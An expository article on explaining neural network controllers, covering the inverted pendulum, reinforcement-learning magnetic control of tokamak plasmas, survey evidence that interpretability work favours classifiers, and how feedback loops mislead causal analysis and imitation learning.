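# Interpretability of neural network controllers that act on their environment

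## What is a neural network controller, and what would it mean to explain one?

A controller is a rule that maps measurements of a system to actions on that system. A household thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature, turns the heating on when the reading drops below one value, and turns it off when the reading rises above another. Control engineers call the system a controller acts on the plant, here the room and its radiators. The plant's state is everything about it that affects what it does next, so the state includes the temperature of the walls and of the water in the pipes, even though the thermostat measures neither. The thermostat's only actions are switching the heating on and off. Any other outside influence on the plant, such as someone opening a window, is a disturbance.

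The heating changes the temperature, and the temperature then switches the heating. This circular dependence is called feedback, and the controller and plant together form a closed loop. A timer could also heat the room, but it would not respond to the open window. In a neural network controller, a trained network replaces the thermostat's rule. It takes in sensor readings and outputs commands to motors, valves or power supplies. A fraction of a second later, the cycle repeats with new readings that partly result from the last commands. "Control" here means feedback control of a physical or simulated system, not steering a language model's text.

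A thermostat needs no explanation because its rule fits in a sentence. A neural network's rule is just as open to inspection, since anyone with the file can look up every weight, but a person can learn almost nothing from the weights about how the machine will behave.

### The inverted pendulum

The running example is a rod hinged to the top of a cart and balanced upright, like a broom on an open palm. The system's state consists of four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity v, the rod's angle θ from the vertical, and the rate ω at which that angle changes. The action is a horizontal push on the cart, written as the acceleration u it produces. The goal is to keep the rod upright and the cart near the middle of its track.

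For a light rod of length ℓ with a weight at its tip, Newton's laws give

ℓ · dω/dt = g sin θ − u cos θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term tips the rod further over. The second shows the remedy, which is to push the cart towards the lean so that it gets back under the weight. With no push at all, a small lean on a one-metre rod soon doubles about every 0.22 seconds.

The simple controller u = k₁θ + k₂ω is enough to control the angle. If k₁ is larger than g and k₂ is positive, substituting it into the small-angle equation gives the equation of a damped spring, so the lean dies away. Bringing the cart back to the middle takes two more terms. If the cart is too far to the right, the controller must first push it further right, which looks wrong but tips the rod to the left, so the cart can then move left without dropping it.

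A closed loop is stable over a region if it returns to its target state from every starting state in that region. The region matters because no controller can recover from some starting states. For example, if the motor can accelerate the cart at no more than 5 metres per second squared, no controller can catch a rod that starts from rest at more than about 27 degrees from upright, because past that angle gravity tips the rod over even when the cart accelerates as hard as it can. Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases throughout every run.

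### Notation, and two ways to train

The general picture takes three lines:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

oₜ = h(sₜ)

aₜ = π(oₜ)

The next state depends on the present state s, the action a and the disturbance w. The measurement o depends on the state but usually omits part of it. The controller π, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, turns the measurement into an action. For the pendulum, s is (x, v, θ, ω), a is u, and w might be a draught or a sticky wheel. If the sensors report only x and θ, the controller has to work out the speeds v and ω from successive readings or do without them. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same scheme with the usual reinforcement-learning terms, calling the controller the "agent" and the plant the "environment".

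Reinforcement learning adds a reward rₜ, a number that scores each step. For the pendulum it could be −θ² − 0.1x², which is zero when everything is in place and negative otherwise. The return is the total over a run,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return that a given controller collects on average when it starts from state s. For a good pendulum controller it lies near zero around the upright position and drops steeply beyond the angle from which the motor can no longer recover.

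To train such a controller, developers run the closed loop many times, nearly always in a simulator, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that led to higher returns. Many of these algorithms train the controller, called the actor, alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates the value function to guide the actor's training. Only the actor is deployed, and Tracey and colleagues point out that the deployed system does not compute the reward either. The deployed network therefore includes neither an explicit statement of its goal nor a forecast of how well it will do, which makes it harder to explain.

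Imitation learning needs no reward. Developers record an expert, either a person or an existing controller, and fit the network so that π(oᵢ) is close to the expert's action aᵢ on every recorded example. They can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes using expert demonstrations to give reinforcement learning a head start where trials on the real system are slow or costly. Someone explaining a network trained with a reward can at least check its behaviour against a written objective, but with pure imitation they have only a record of the expert's actions, without the reasons for them.

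### Tokamaks: neural controllers on real machines

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that holds a hot, electrically charged gas, the plasma, in a magnetic field for research on nuclear fusion. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement but makes it unstable, so even a slight drift up or down grows until the plasma hits the wall. The inverted pendulum is unstable in the same way, but its fall is much slower. In the device simulated in *Praxist* (2026), an uncontrolled drift doubles in about 1.5 milliseconds, roughly 150 times faster than for the one-metre rod, which leaves time for about three corrections per doubling.

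Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, gave one network full magnetic control of a plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network replaced a conventional design that uses separate controllers for the plasma's current and position, with an outer loop that estimates its shape in real time. It converted magnetic measurements directly into voltages for 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The team trained it entirely in a simulator and ran it on the tokamak without further tuning. A traditional controller formed the plasma before the network took over. In a test that stretched the plasma, moved it and wound it down again, the boundary stayed within 0.75 cm of its target (root mean square), against a reasonable aim of 2 cm. Another network maintained two separate "droplets" of plasma for the full 200 milliseconds of the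 experiment. Tracey and colleagues later improved the accuracy of the simulated shape by up to 65% and ran the upgraded controllers on the same tokamak.

The method has since spread to other machines. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) reported the first magnetic control by reinforcement learning on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their network is tiny by current standards, with around 38,000 weights connecting 132 inputs, 256 hidden units and 18 outputs, and it issues a command every 250 microseconds. One version usually kept the average error in the plasma's boundary within 1.2 cm, but the controllers were typically off by about 4 cm in the height of the X-point, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself.

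Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a network to follow moving targets even when some magnetic sensors had failed. They blanked out a random 30% of the sensors in each training run so that one network could handle different sensor failures. The network then steered the plasma through two manoeuvres on DIII-D. It was less accurate than DIII-D's conventional controller in a separate simulator with one steady target, where its average shape error was 4.50 cm, compared with 1.87 cm for the conventional controller.

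The closest match to the pendulum is the vertical controller described in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026), built for a device run by the Chinese company ENN. Of 251 recent discharges on the device, 38% had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical drift accounted for 77% of the identified causes. In its basic form, the network takes one input, the plasma's height, and outputs one voltage. It held the plasma steady during its control window in more than ten discharges. In seven representative ones, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about as good as the existing controller's, and it used less voltage.

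Neural networks have also controlled tokamak systems other than the magnets. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a model learned from about 16,000 past DIII-D discharges, then used the networks to adjust heating and gas supply. They tested each task in one real discharge. The error was about 20% of the target for the plasma's rotation and 52% for its electron temperature, so the results show little more so far than that the controller can run on a real tokamak.

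In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) say that a conventional controller can perform better in real time than their own simulated neural network controller. The networks offer less design work for each new plasma shape, tolerance of lost sensors, or gentler use of the coils. An engineer has to weigh those benefits against the loss of a controller whose few gains and loops colleagues already know how to interpret.

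### What people ask, and who asks it

People often want an explanation of a single action. An operator who sees the cart pushed right when it is already too far right wants to know why, and the reason is what the push makes possible a moment later. Sonker and colleagues faced a similar question when the plasma's rotation had fallen too low and their network turned up the microwave heating, which warms electrons and does not push the plasma round. They hypothesise that more heating lowers the plasma's density, which reduces its inertia and so makes it spin faster. This may well be right, but a single rotation discharge cannot rule out other explanations. They also note that other combinations of heating could have met the same target, so even a correct explanation of why the action worked would not explain why the network produced that action rather than another.

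People also ask what a controller is trying to do. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the owners and operators of real systems want reassurance about a controller's intentions, especially when it finds an unexpected way to run the plant. A fixed function can be said to "try" only loosely, in the sense that its actions serve some outcome. The reward is the natural place to look for that outcome, and behaviour alone can mislead. The EXL-50U network's reward at each step depends only on how much closer the plasma came to the midplane. The network also uses little voltage, which an onlooker might mistake for an attempt to save power, but this is a by-product, since the reward has no term for voltage. Degrave and colleagues used rewards and early stops to keep training away from conditions that their simulator represented poorly. A controller may therefore avoid some plasma state because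 the simulator models it poorly, even if the state is not dangerous.

A certifier, who must approve the controller before it runs, cares most about what it would do in states that nobody has yet seen. One way to find out is to create such a state, as Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) did in simulation in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*. They added a false offset to the measurement of the plasma's stored energy without changing the plasma or the targets. The network adjusted its commands, which is evidence that it uses feedback rather than replaying a memorised sequence for each target. Certifiers can also rely on safeguards such as hard-coded safety limits. In one DIII-D experiment in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), a learned controller fully decides the commands within such limits.

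Finally, an accident investigator asks why a particular run went wrong. Subbotin and colleagues examined a mild case in which the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall than intended. They traced this to the combination of higher plasma pressure than in the reference discharge and the network driving 15% less total current through the coils. Because neither factor was sufficient alone, an account of the network that left out the plasma could not have explained the drift.

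Researchers answer these questions in two broad ways. One is to explain the network after training without changing it, for example by scoring how much each sensor contributed to a command. This is called a post-hoc explanation. The other is to use a controller that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read the controller itself, as with the thermostat or the two-gain rule for the pendulum. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite work that searches for a short, readable program to match a trained network. Such a program belongs to the second category if it replaces the network as the plant's controller. If the network continues to control the plant, the program is a post-hoc description of the network and may be wrong.

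Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one action in one state, and a global one covers the controller's behaviour across all the states it may meet. For the rule u = k₁θ + k₂ω, the same explanation is both local and global, because the same two numbers determine how the push depends on the lean in every state. A network's response to a little more lean can be strong at two degrees, weak at ten and reversed at twenty, so an accurate explanation of one push may not apply to the next. The basic EXL-50U network has one input and one output, so an engineer could plot its whole rule as a curve. The TCV controllers take in 92 sensor readings plus their targets and set 19 voltages, which is too many variables to plot in this way.

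## Why has interpretability research concentrated on classifiers and predictors?

Most tools for explaining networks that are too large to plot come from work on classifiers and predictors. A classifier sorts its input into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, and a predictor estimates a number, such as the price of a house. A controller network also turns numbers into numbers, so many of these tools will run on it with little change. But researchers designed them for models whose outputs do not affect the next input.

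Lipton (2018) explicitly limits *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with correct outputs, and leaves out reinforcement learning. He chose this scope because supervised learning dominated real-world applications at the time, and because he wanted to examine the common claim that linear models are interpretable while deep networks are not. One of his examples of post-hoc explanation still comes from reinforcement learning, with a second network describing the learner's strategy in words.

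*"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known interpretability tools. As the title indicates, LIME is meant to explain the predictions of classifiers, whatever their internal design. To explain one prediction, it makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation, because they show which features pushed the prediction up or down near the original input.

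Surveys of the field confirm the pattern. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers from twelve leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a way of explaining a machine-learning model, 63% dealt with classification and 64% explained single predictions. The reviewers warn that their choice of conferences may have affected the classification figure, and none of the twelve specialises in robotics or control. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, lists clustering, regression, classification, detection and segmentation as the typical tasks of the models being explained, but does not list control.

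More recently, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, used keywords to sort 3,488 journal articles on explainable AI into 29 themes. The themes include brain tumours, plant diseases, financial fraud and concrete mixtures, but none has control or reinforcement learning among its most characteristic keywords. When they grouped the same articles by shared references instead, reinforcement learning appeared only in the label of a cluster of seven papers. These results probably understate the amount of research on control and reinforcement learning, because they searched only for titles containing "explainable AI" or a close variant. They would have missed a paper called "Explainable reinforcement learning for ship docking".

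Control researchers have noticed the mismatch. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, object that standard methods explain static relationships and often overlook the feedback between a controller and its plant. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, add that an explanation that fits a controller's inputs and outputs well may not capture how the closed loop behaves. Both groups propose their own remedies, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but the pendulum case supports their criticism.

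For two controllers of the rod's angle, u = 9θ + 2ω and u = 11θ + 2ω, LIME would recover the coefficients almost exactly, and the two explanations would look much the same. Both controllers push towards the lean, and push harder when the lean is bigger. But only the second keeps the rod up, because its coefficient of θ is above g, which is about 9.8. That threshold comes from the plant, so nobody could find it by studying the network alone.

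### What caused the concentration

Lipton's remark about real-world applications is direct evidence of one author's motive. The citation data of Aria and colleagues suggest how the focus on classifiers and predictors then spread. Articles that build on Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image behind a classification, extend to brain scans and plant diseases, and those that build on ensembles of decision trees extend to remote sensing and fraud detection. Researchers seem to apply existing methods to any new field that has the right kind of data. Public collections of labelled images and tables would make this easy. The supply of datasets plausibly steered the field, but this has not been shown.

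There is better evidence that single predictions are convenient to study. Each has one input and one output, so researchers can score its explanation with little effort. In a common test, they mask the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Nauta and colleagues examined 49 papers that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing a new one, and found that 82% dealt with single predictions. They suggest that explanations of single predictions may be easier to apply and compare.

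The preference for studying single outputs also appears in research on language models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many studies of these models' internals look at the prediction of a single next token (a word or part of a word). In normal use, the model writes many tokens, and each one becomes part of its next input. Researchers left out this feedback loop to get something they could study. This doesn't prove that convenience caused the focus on classifiers.

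Testing an explanation of a controller in operation also requires the plant or a simulator, which takes extra resources. In the method of Yin and colleagues, the step that imitates the controller's outputs might run for 2,000 iterations, while the step that compares closed-loop runs gets about 50 because it has to simulate the plant. But the lack of a simulator is a weak explanation for the neglect of controllers, since the people who train them usually have one. It is probably a greater obstacle for outsiders who want to study someone else's controller, though this too is a guess.

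Law and public concern were clearly part of the reason. Lipton opens with decisions about jobs, loans and bail, then discusses the idea of a legal right to explanation and the fear that predictions of reoffending discriminate by race. He notes that FICO, the credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A person who is refused a loan can ask for reasons and contest them, but a controller that sets the voltage on a tokamak coil makes no such decision about a person. Concern for people's rights can't explain all of the research, though, because researchers went on to interpret models dealing with concrete, solar panels and diseased leaves.

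Decisions about people also involve feedback. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma, presumably because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might receive less of it, and the prediction would no longer hold. Lipton treats a model's effect on its own future inputs as a problem for prediction, whereas a controller is meant to have that effect.

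Interpretability researchers have more recently put a great deal of effort into language models. Language processing, including language models, is the fifth-largest theme in Aria and colleagues' map, with 218 articles. Language models may have prolonged the concentration on classifiers and predictors, but they cannot have started it, because Nauta and colleagues found it in papers from 2020 and earlier, at least two years before the release of ChatGPT. None of these surveys measured whether language models attracted people who might otherwise have worked on controllers.

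### Explainable reinforcement learning

Researchers have also studied how to explain systems that act. Explainable reinforcement learning has a substantial literature, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from it and neighbouring fields. Yin and colleagues cite work on explaining controllers for physical systems, with applications to ship docking, vehicle powertrains, emergency response in power systems and energy use in buildings.

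Earlier reviewers borrowed their categories from explainable AI in general. Puiutta and Veith (2020), for example, adapted a general taxonomy in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorting methods into local or global and into post-hoc or interpretable by design. Saulières instead classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain the whole policy, a single action, or a sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment.

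The method of explanation depends on the target. To explain a whole policy, a researcher can put it in a readable form, summarise it with selected episodes, make the description of the environment easier to read, or build visual tools for exploring the behaviour. Readable forms are the most popular. Saulières lists 54 papers that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit one to an existing opaque policy. Decision trees are the most common form in the second group. To explain a single action, many researchers score the importance of each input, usually with heatmaps that work only when the input is an image. Others describe the outcome that the agent can expect from the action.

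Saulières found 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences, and attributes this imbalance to the influence of methods for classifiers, nearly all of which explain either one decision or the whole model. Saulières presents this explanation as an assumption, but it is a reasonable one. Classifiers have no counterpart to a sequence of actions, so a researcher who starts from a classifier method has nothing to adapt for explaining one.

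Researchers also have trouble telling which explainable reinforcement learning methods work. Of the 238 papers that belong squarely to the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method from the field, and 55 include a user study. Saulières adds that researchers lack a unified way to compare methods of different types.

### Interventions and runs in work on language models

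Much of the recent debate about what counts as good evidence in interpretability concerns language models. For example, *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) arranges evidence on a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

If some pattern of internal activity predicts refusals, researchers have found an association. If they set that activity to a chosen value and refusals become more common, they have shown the effect of an intervention. A counterfactual claim is about one past case, such as the claim that a model would have refused a prompt that got past its safeguards if its internal activity had been different. Evidence that supports one of these kinds of claim is not enough to support the next.

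Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence allows. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The usual evidence shows only that these features reconstruct the activity well or match a description, yet people tend to read them as the model's own concepts. Disabling a group of components and measuring the change in behaviour can show that those components affect the behaviour, but not that they are the only mechanism involved.

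Orgad and colleagues propose a more practical standard. They call an interpretability result actionable if it leads people to make a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They rate work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the researchers have tested it. In their view, the field lacks clear signals of success, whereas new methods elsewhere in machine learning must show gains on established benchmarks. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

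In one successful case from robotics, researchers estimated how each recorded demonstration had affected a robot's learning, removed the harmful ones, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. This explanation of the controller led to a specific change, and the researchers could test that change by measuring the robot's performance.

Researchers who study language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, have also found limits to explaining single outputs. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) used LIME and Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by a rule from game theory, to find which aspects of an agent's behaviour were associated with success across many runs. These scores could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. To find that out, they gave the run's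 full log to another language model, which marked each kind of fault without knowing whether the run had succeeded.

Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with this fault had a 49% lower chance of success. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, this is an association, because nobody induced the fault and observed the result. The approach also depends on logs that a language model can read, with named tools and written reasoning, whereas a tokamak controller's log holds only sensor readings and voltages.

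### What is still missing

The gap is therefore narrower than it appears from the figures on classifiers. Researchers can already score how much each input contributes to a controller's command, or fit a readable policy to the controller's behaviour. They can also intervene on a network's internals, but in language models they usually measure the effect on that network's output. A similar experiment on a controller would have to keep the control loop running after the intervention, because feedback may cancel the change in the command within a few steps, or the change may grow until, in a balancing task, the rod falls.

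Such experiments would also supply the clear signal of success that Orgad and colleagues find lacking. Engineers can see whether a rod stays up, and they can measure how far a plasma's boundary lies from its target. If an explanation implies that a certain change to the controller will reduce that distance, they can test it by making the change. But researchers have no agreed practice for scoring explanations this way, and engineers have few methods for finding out why a whole run went wrong.

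## What changes when a network's outputs alter its next inputs?

The log of a running controller records sensor readings and the controller's actions at each step. In a closed loop, the readings affect the actions and the actions affect later readings, so a pattern in the log can come from the controller, the plant (the system it controls) or both. An analyst who attributes the pattern to only one of these effects can get the size or even the sign of that effect wrong.

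Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual helps us see which questions we can answer from a log. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind applied it to systems that act. They write an association as P(Y = y | X = x), which describes the cases where X happened to equal x, and an intervention as P(Y = y | do(X = x)), where "do" means that someone sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it.

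For a controller that heats a room, a question about association is how much heating usually goes with a room that is too warm. A question about intervention is how much warmer the room gets if someone turns the heating up by one unit and holds it there. If the room was half a degree too warm at three o'clock yesterday, a counterfactual question might be how warm it would have been then if the heating had stayed at its usual level.

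### A heating log that misleads

Let y be the temperature error, in degrees above the target. Let d be the disturbance, meaning the error that the weather and the people in the room would cause if the heating never changed. Let u be the controller's adjustment to the heating, measured by the degrees it adds. If the room responds at once,

y = d + u

u = −9y

Substituting the control law into the first equation gives y = d − 9y, so

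y = 0.1d and u = −0.9d

On a day that would have left the room 5 degrees too warm, the controller removes 4.5 of them and half a degree remains.

Now suppose an analyst has a log of y and u but not of d, and wants to know how strongly the heating warms the room. The obvious step is to regress y on u. The slope is

cov(y, u) / var(u) = (0.1 × −0.9) / 0.9² = −1/9

Raising u by one unit while holding d fixed raises y by one degree, but the slope of −1/9, read as a causal effect, would mean that an extra unit of heating cools the room by a ninth of a degree. More data would not correct this error, because every point lies exactly on the line, which is the control law, u = −9y, with its axes swapped. The heating is high when the room is cold because the controller turned it up, so the slope comes from the controller's rule and gives no information about the heater's effect on the room.

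Other controllers leave almost no correlation between their output and the variable they control. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller whose output follows the accumulated error, with a disturbance that changed slowly compared with the controller's response. The correlation between the output and the controlled variable was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller had no sensor for the disturbance. Many methods for inferring causes from observed data assume that a cause correlates with its effect. Kennaway argues that no such method can work on a control system, because a good controller removes the correlations that the method needs.

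Engineers still estimate plants from closed-loop logs, often because they cannot switch the controller off. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) teaches students that several standard methods give biased results on such data, and how to work around the bias. Suppose the people in the room also move the target by r degrees, for reasons unrelated to the weather, while y is still measured from the old target. The control law becomes u = 9(r − y), which gives y = 0.1d + 0.9r and u = 0.9r − 0.9d. The parts of u and y that depend on r are both 0.9r, so their ratio is 1, which is the true effect of the heating.

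This is a simple version of the course's two-stage method. It works because someone outside the loop changed the target, so the log contained an intervention, even though nobody meant it as an experiment. Kennaway's pessimism applies when the analyst does not know which variable drives which, but the students know that u is the input and y is the output. Knowing the controller can also help. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes how to train a network to model a possibly unstable plant from closed-loop data by considering only plants that the known controller would stabilise. In numerical comparisons, this was more accurate than fitting the inputs and outputs directly.

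### The states in the log depend on the controller

A controller that keeps a rod within two degrees of upright produces almost no readings at ten degrees, so an explanation fitted to its log is untested there. The explanation may be needed at that angle as soon as the rod gets heavier or the motor wears. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in the inputs distributional shift. A classifier's inputs usually shift because the outside world changes, but in a closed loop a new controller is enough to shift them, because different actions lead to different states.

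An explanation that fits a log perfectly can fail after such a change. In the heating example, u = −9y and u = −0.9d fit the log equally well. The first formula describes a controller that responds to the room's temperature, and the second describes one that measures the disturbance and calculates how much of it to offset. Suppose the heater then loses half its strength, so that y = d + 0.5u. With d at 5 degrees, the room ends up 0.9 degrees too warm under the first formula and 2.75 degrees too warm under the second.

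Kennaway considers the second kind of explanation a common mistake and illustrates it with a candle next to a thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, which turns the furnace down, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who notices that the furnace burns less whenever the candle is lit might look for a candle sensor in the furnace, though it has none.

### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

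In imitation learning, the same problem can impair the controller itself. The network learns from states that an expert visited, but when it runs, its own actions determine its inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light strongly predicts braking in the recordings, the network may learn to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing triggers the first press of the brake. The same network does better with the dashboard masked, although it has less information.

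"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested networks trained to copy an expert on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Only some networks received the expert's previous action, either as an extra input or as a symbol drawn on the screen. All of the networks reached near-zero error on expert data held back from training. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

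De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results from a realistic driving simulation. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out data better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs the expert's actions depend on. They trained one network to work with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. To choose among the subsets, they either asked the expert what to do in states where the subsets led to different actions, or let the network control the plant with each subset and recorded the return. On the two simple tasks, these trial runs found the right inputs within tens of episodes. In Pong, the chosen inputs represented the ball and paddles but not the symbol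 for the previous action. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that each represent one separate thing, which camera pixels do not.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied what they consider the most frequent form of causal confusion, in which the network repeats its last action. They describe a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A rule that copies the previous action matches the driver at every step except the one where the car starts moving, so a car that followed this rule would never leave the light.

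To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on six simulated robots. The networks received only the joint positions at the last two steps, which were enough to infer the previous action. The researchers then measured how well nine past actions predicted the next one. For all six robots, the network's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and for a one-legged hopper the prediction error was about an eighth as large. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement. Hiding the past is a poor solution, since networks given two steps still did better than networks given one on five of the six robots.

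Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the first network's internal summary of its inputs, and trained the first network to prevent this. To avoid removing useful information, they also gave the second network the current action, so that training didn't push the first network to remove information shared by the previous and current actions. The walking robot's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. A simulated humanoid's reward rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert.

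Researchers still disagree about the underlying fault. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, cite earlier work that blamed covariate shift, in which feedback carries the network to inputs unlike those it learned from, rather than causal confusion. The successful remedies do not settle the matter, because asking the expert about states the network has reached should help under either explanation. With 1,000 such queries, Wen and colleagues' walker performed nearly as well as the expert. Guo and colleagues call these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because each case has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert.

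Guo and colleagues studied a new case, in which a small network corrects a large robot model whose weights stay fixed. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes over, and the small network learns the difference h − b between the person's action h and the model's action b. If b is one of its inputs, the network can produce −b by copying, but it must still learn h from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the difference then has the same solutions as learning h directly, so they leave b out of the inputs. On a real task of inserting a plug into a socket, success rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data. This result compares the corrected robot with the uncorrected one, so it does not isolate the benefit of leaving out b.

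### A better predictor that made a worse controller

These networks all imitated someone, but a network that models the plant can also predict well and control badly. Pagadala (2026) found this in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, using 64 simulated neurons that fire faster under brighter light. At each step, a network predicts the next firing rate for each of 101 possible light levels. The controller then picks the level that should bring the rate closest to its target, with small penalties for bright light and sudden changes. The neurons' sensitivity to light varies between simulated plants, and the controller does not receive its value.

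Training the network for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 900 reduced its prediction error to about 1.4 Hz, down from 1.61–1.85 Hz. But control got worse at every sensitivity except the lowest. In the middle of the sensitivity range, the average distance from the target rate rose from 1.31 to 1.89 Hz, and at the highest sensitivity it rose from 2.61 to 4.47 Hz.

The bias in the heating log cannot explain this, because Pagadala set the light at random while collecting the training data. The network learned from interventions on many plants, but the effect of light it predicted varied too little between them. When Pagadala gave the network a running estimate of the current plant's sensitivity, training for 6,000 passes instead of 900 reduced the control error at high sensitivities by 1.07 Hz, whereas the same change increased the original network's error by 1.09 Hz.

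This account is plausible but incomplete. The briefly trained network was the better controller, even though its predicted effect of light followed the true sensitivity even less closely than the long-trained network's did. The benefits also nearly disappeared when Pagadala made the noise four times as strong. The experiment is still a warning against judging a model of a plant by its prediction error, since a controller depends specifically on the model's predictions of what the controller's actions will do.

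### Places to intervene

An analyst can intervene at several points in a loop. In the heating example, simple algebra gives the effect of a one-degree change at three of them.

| Where | Change | Result once the loop settles | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | The sensor reads 1 degree too high | The room is 0.9 degrees colder | How the controller uses the reading, and what a faulty sensor would do |
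| Plant | A lamp adds 1 degree of heat | The room is 0.1 degrees warmer | How well the whole loop absorbs a disturbance |
| Action | Someone fixes u one unit higher | The room is 1 degree warmer | What the action does to the plant without feedback |
| Network activation | Someone sets a value inside the network | Depends on the network | What that part of the network contributes to the command |

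The lamp and the fixed action both add one degree of heat, but the fixed action has ten times the effect. With the lamp, the controller is still running and takes away 0.9 degrees. Kennaway points out that this makes the controlled variable hard to set. An experimenter must either overpower the controller, which drives it into an unusual state, or settle for adding another disturbance. The controller's resistance to disturbances also provides a test for hidden controllers. If a variable hardly moves when a disturbance should move it, something is probably holding it in place.

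Researchers can also learn different things about an agent's abilities by changing the plant and by changing the action. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, vary the starting state to learn when an agent can carry out an action, and order particular actions to learn their effects. If a delivery robot has only encountered blue crates, someone reading its log might conclude that it can only handle blue ones, and a trial with a red crate would show whether that is true. Their analysis assumes a fully observable, deterministic plant, which rules out most physical machines.

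Déletang and colleagues developed a more general procedure. The analyst puts a trained agent into a simulator and makes changes to see how it reacts. The analyst then chooses a few variables, such as the position of a reward and where the agent ends up, and writes down which might affect which. After estimating the probabilities from many simulated runs, with and without forced changes, the analyst uses this causal model to answer questions and checks the answers in the simulator. Because a seed fixes all the random numbers, the analyst can rewind a run to any step, change one thing and let it continue.

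The researchers demonstrated the procedure in six small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent walks to a junction and turns left or right to collect a reward. The floor is sand when the reward is on the left and grass when it is on the right. Two agents each succeeded in about 99% of the runs that followed this pattern. When the researchers moved the reward without changing the floor, one agent still found it almost every time. The other went to the correct side only about half the time, because it was using the floor to decide which way to turn.

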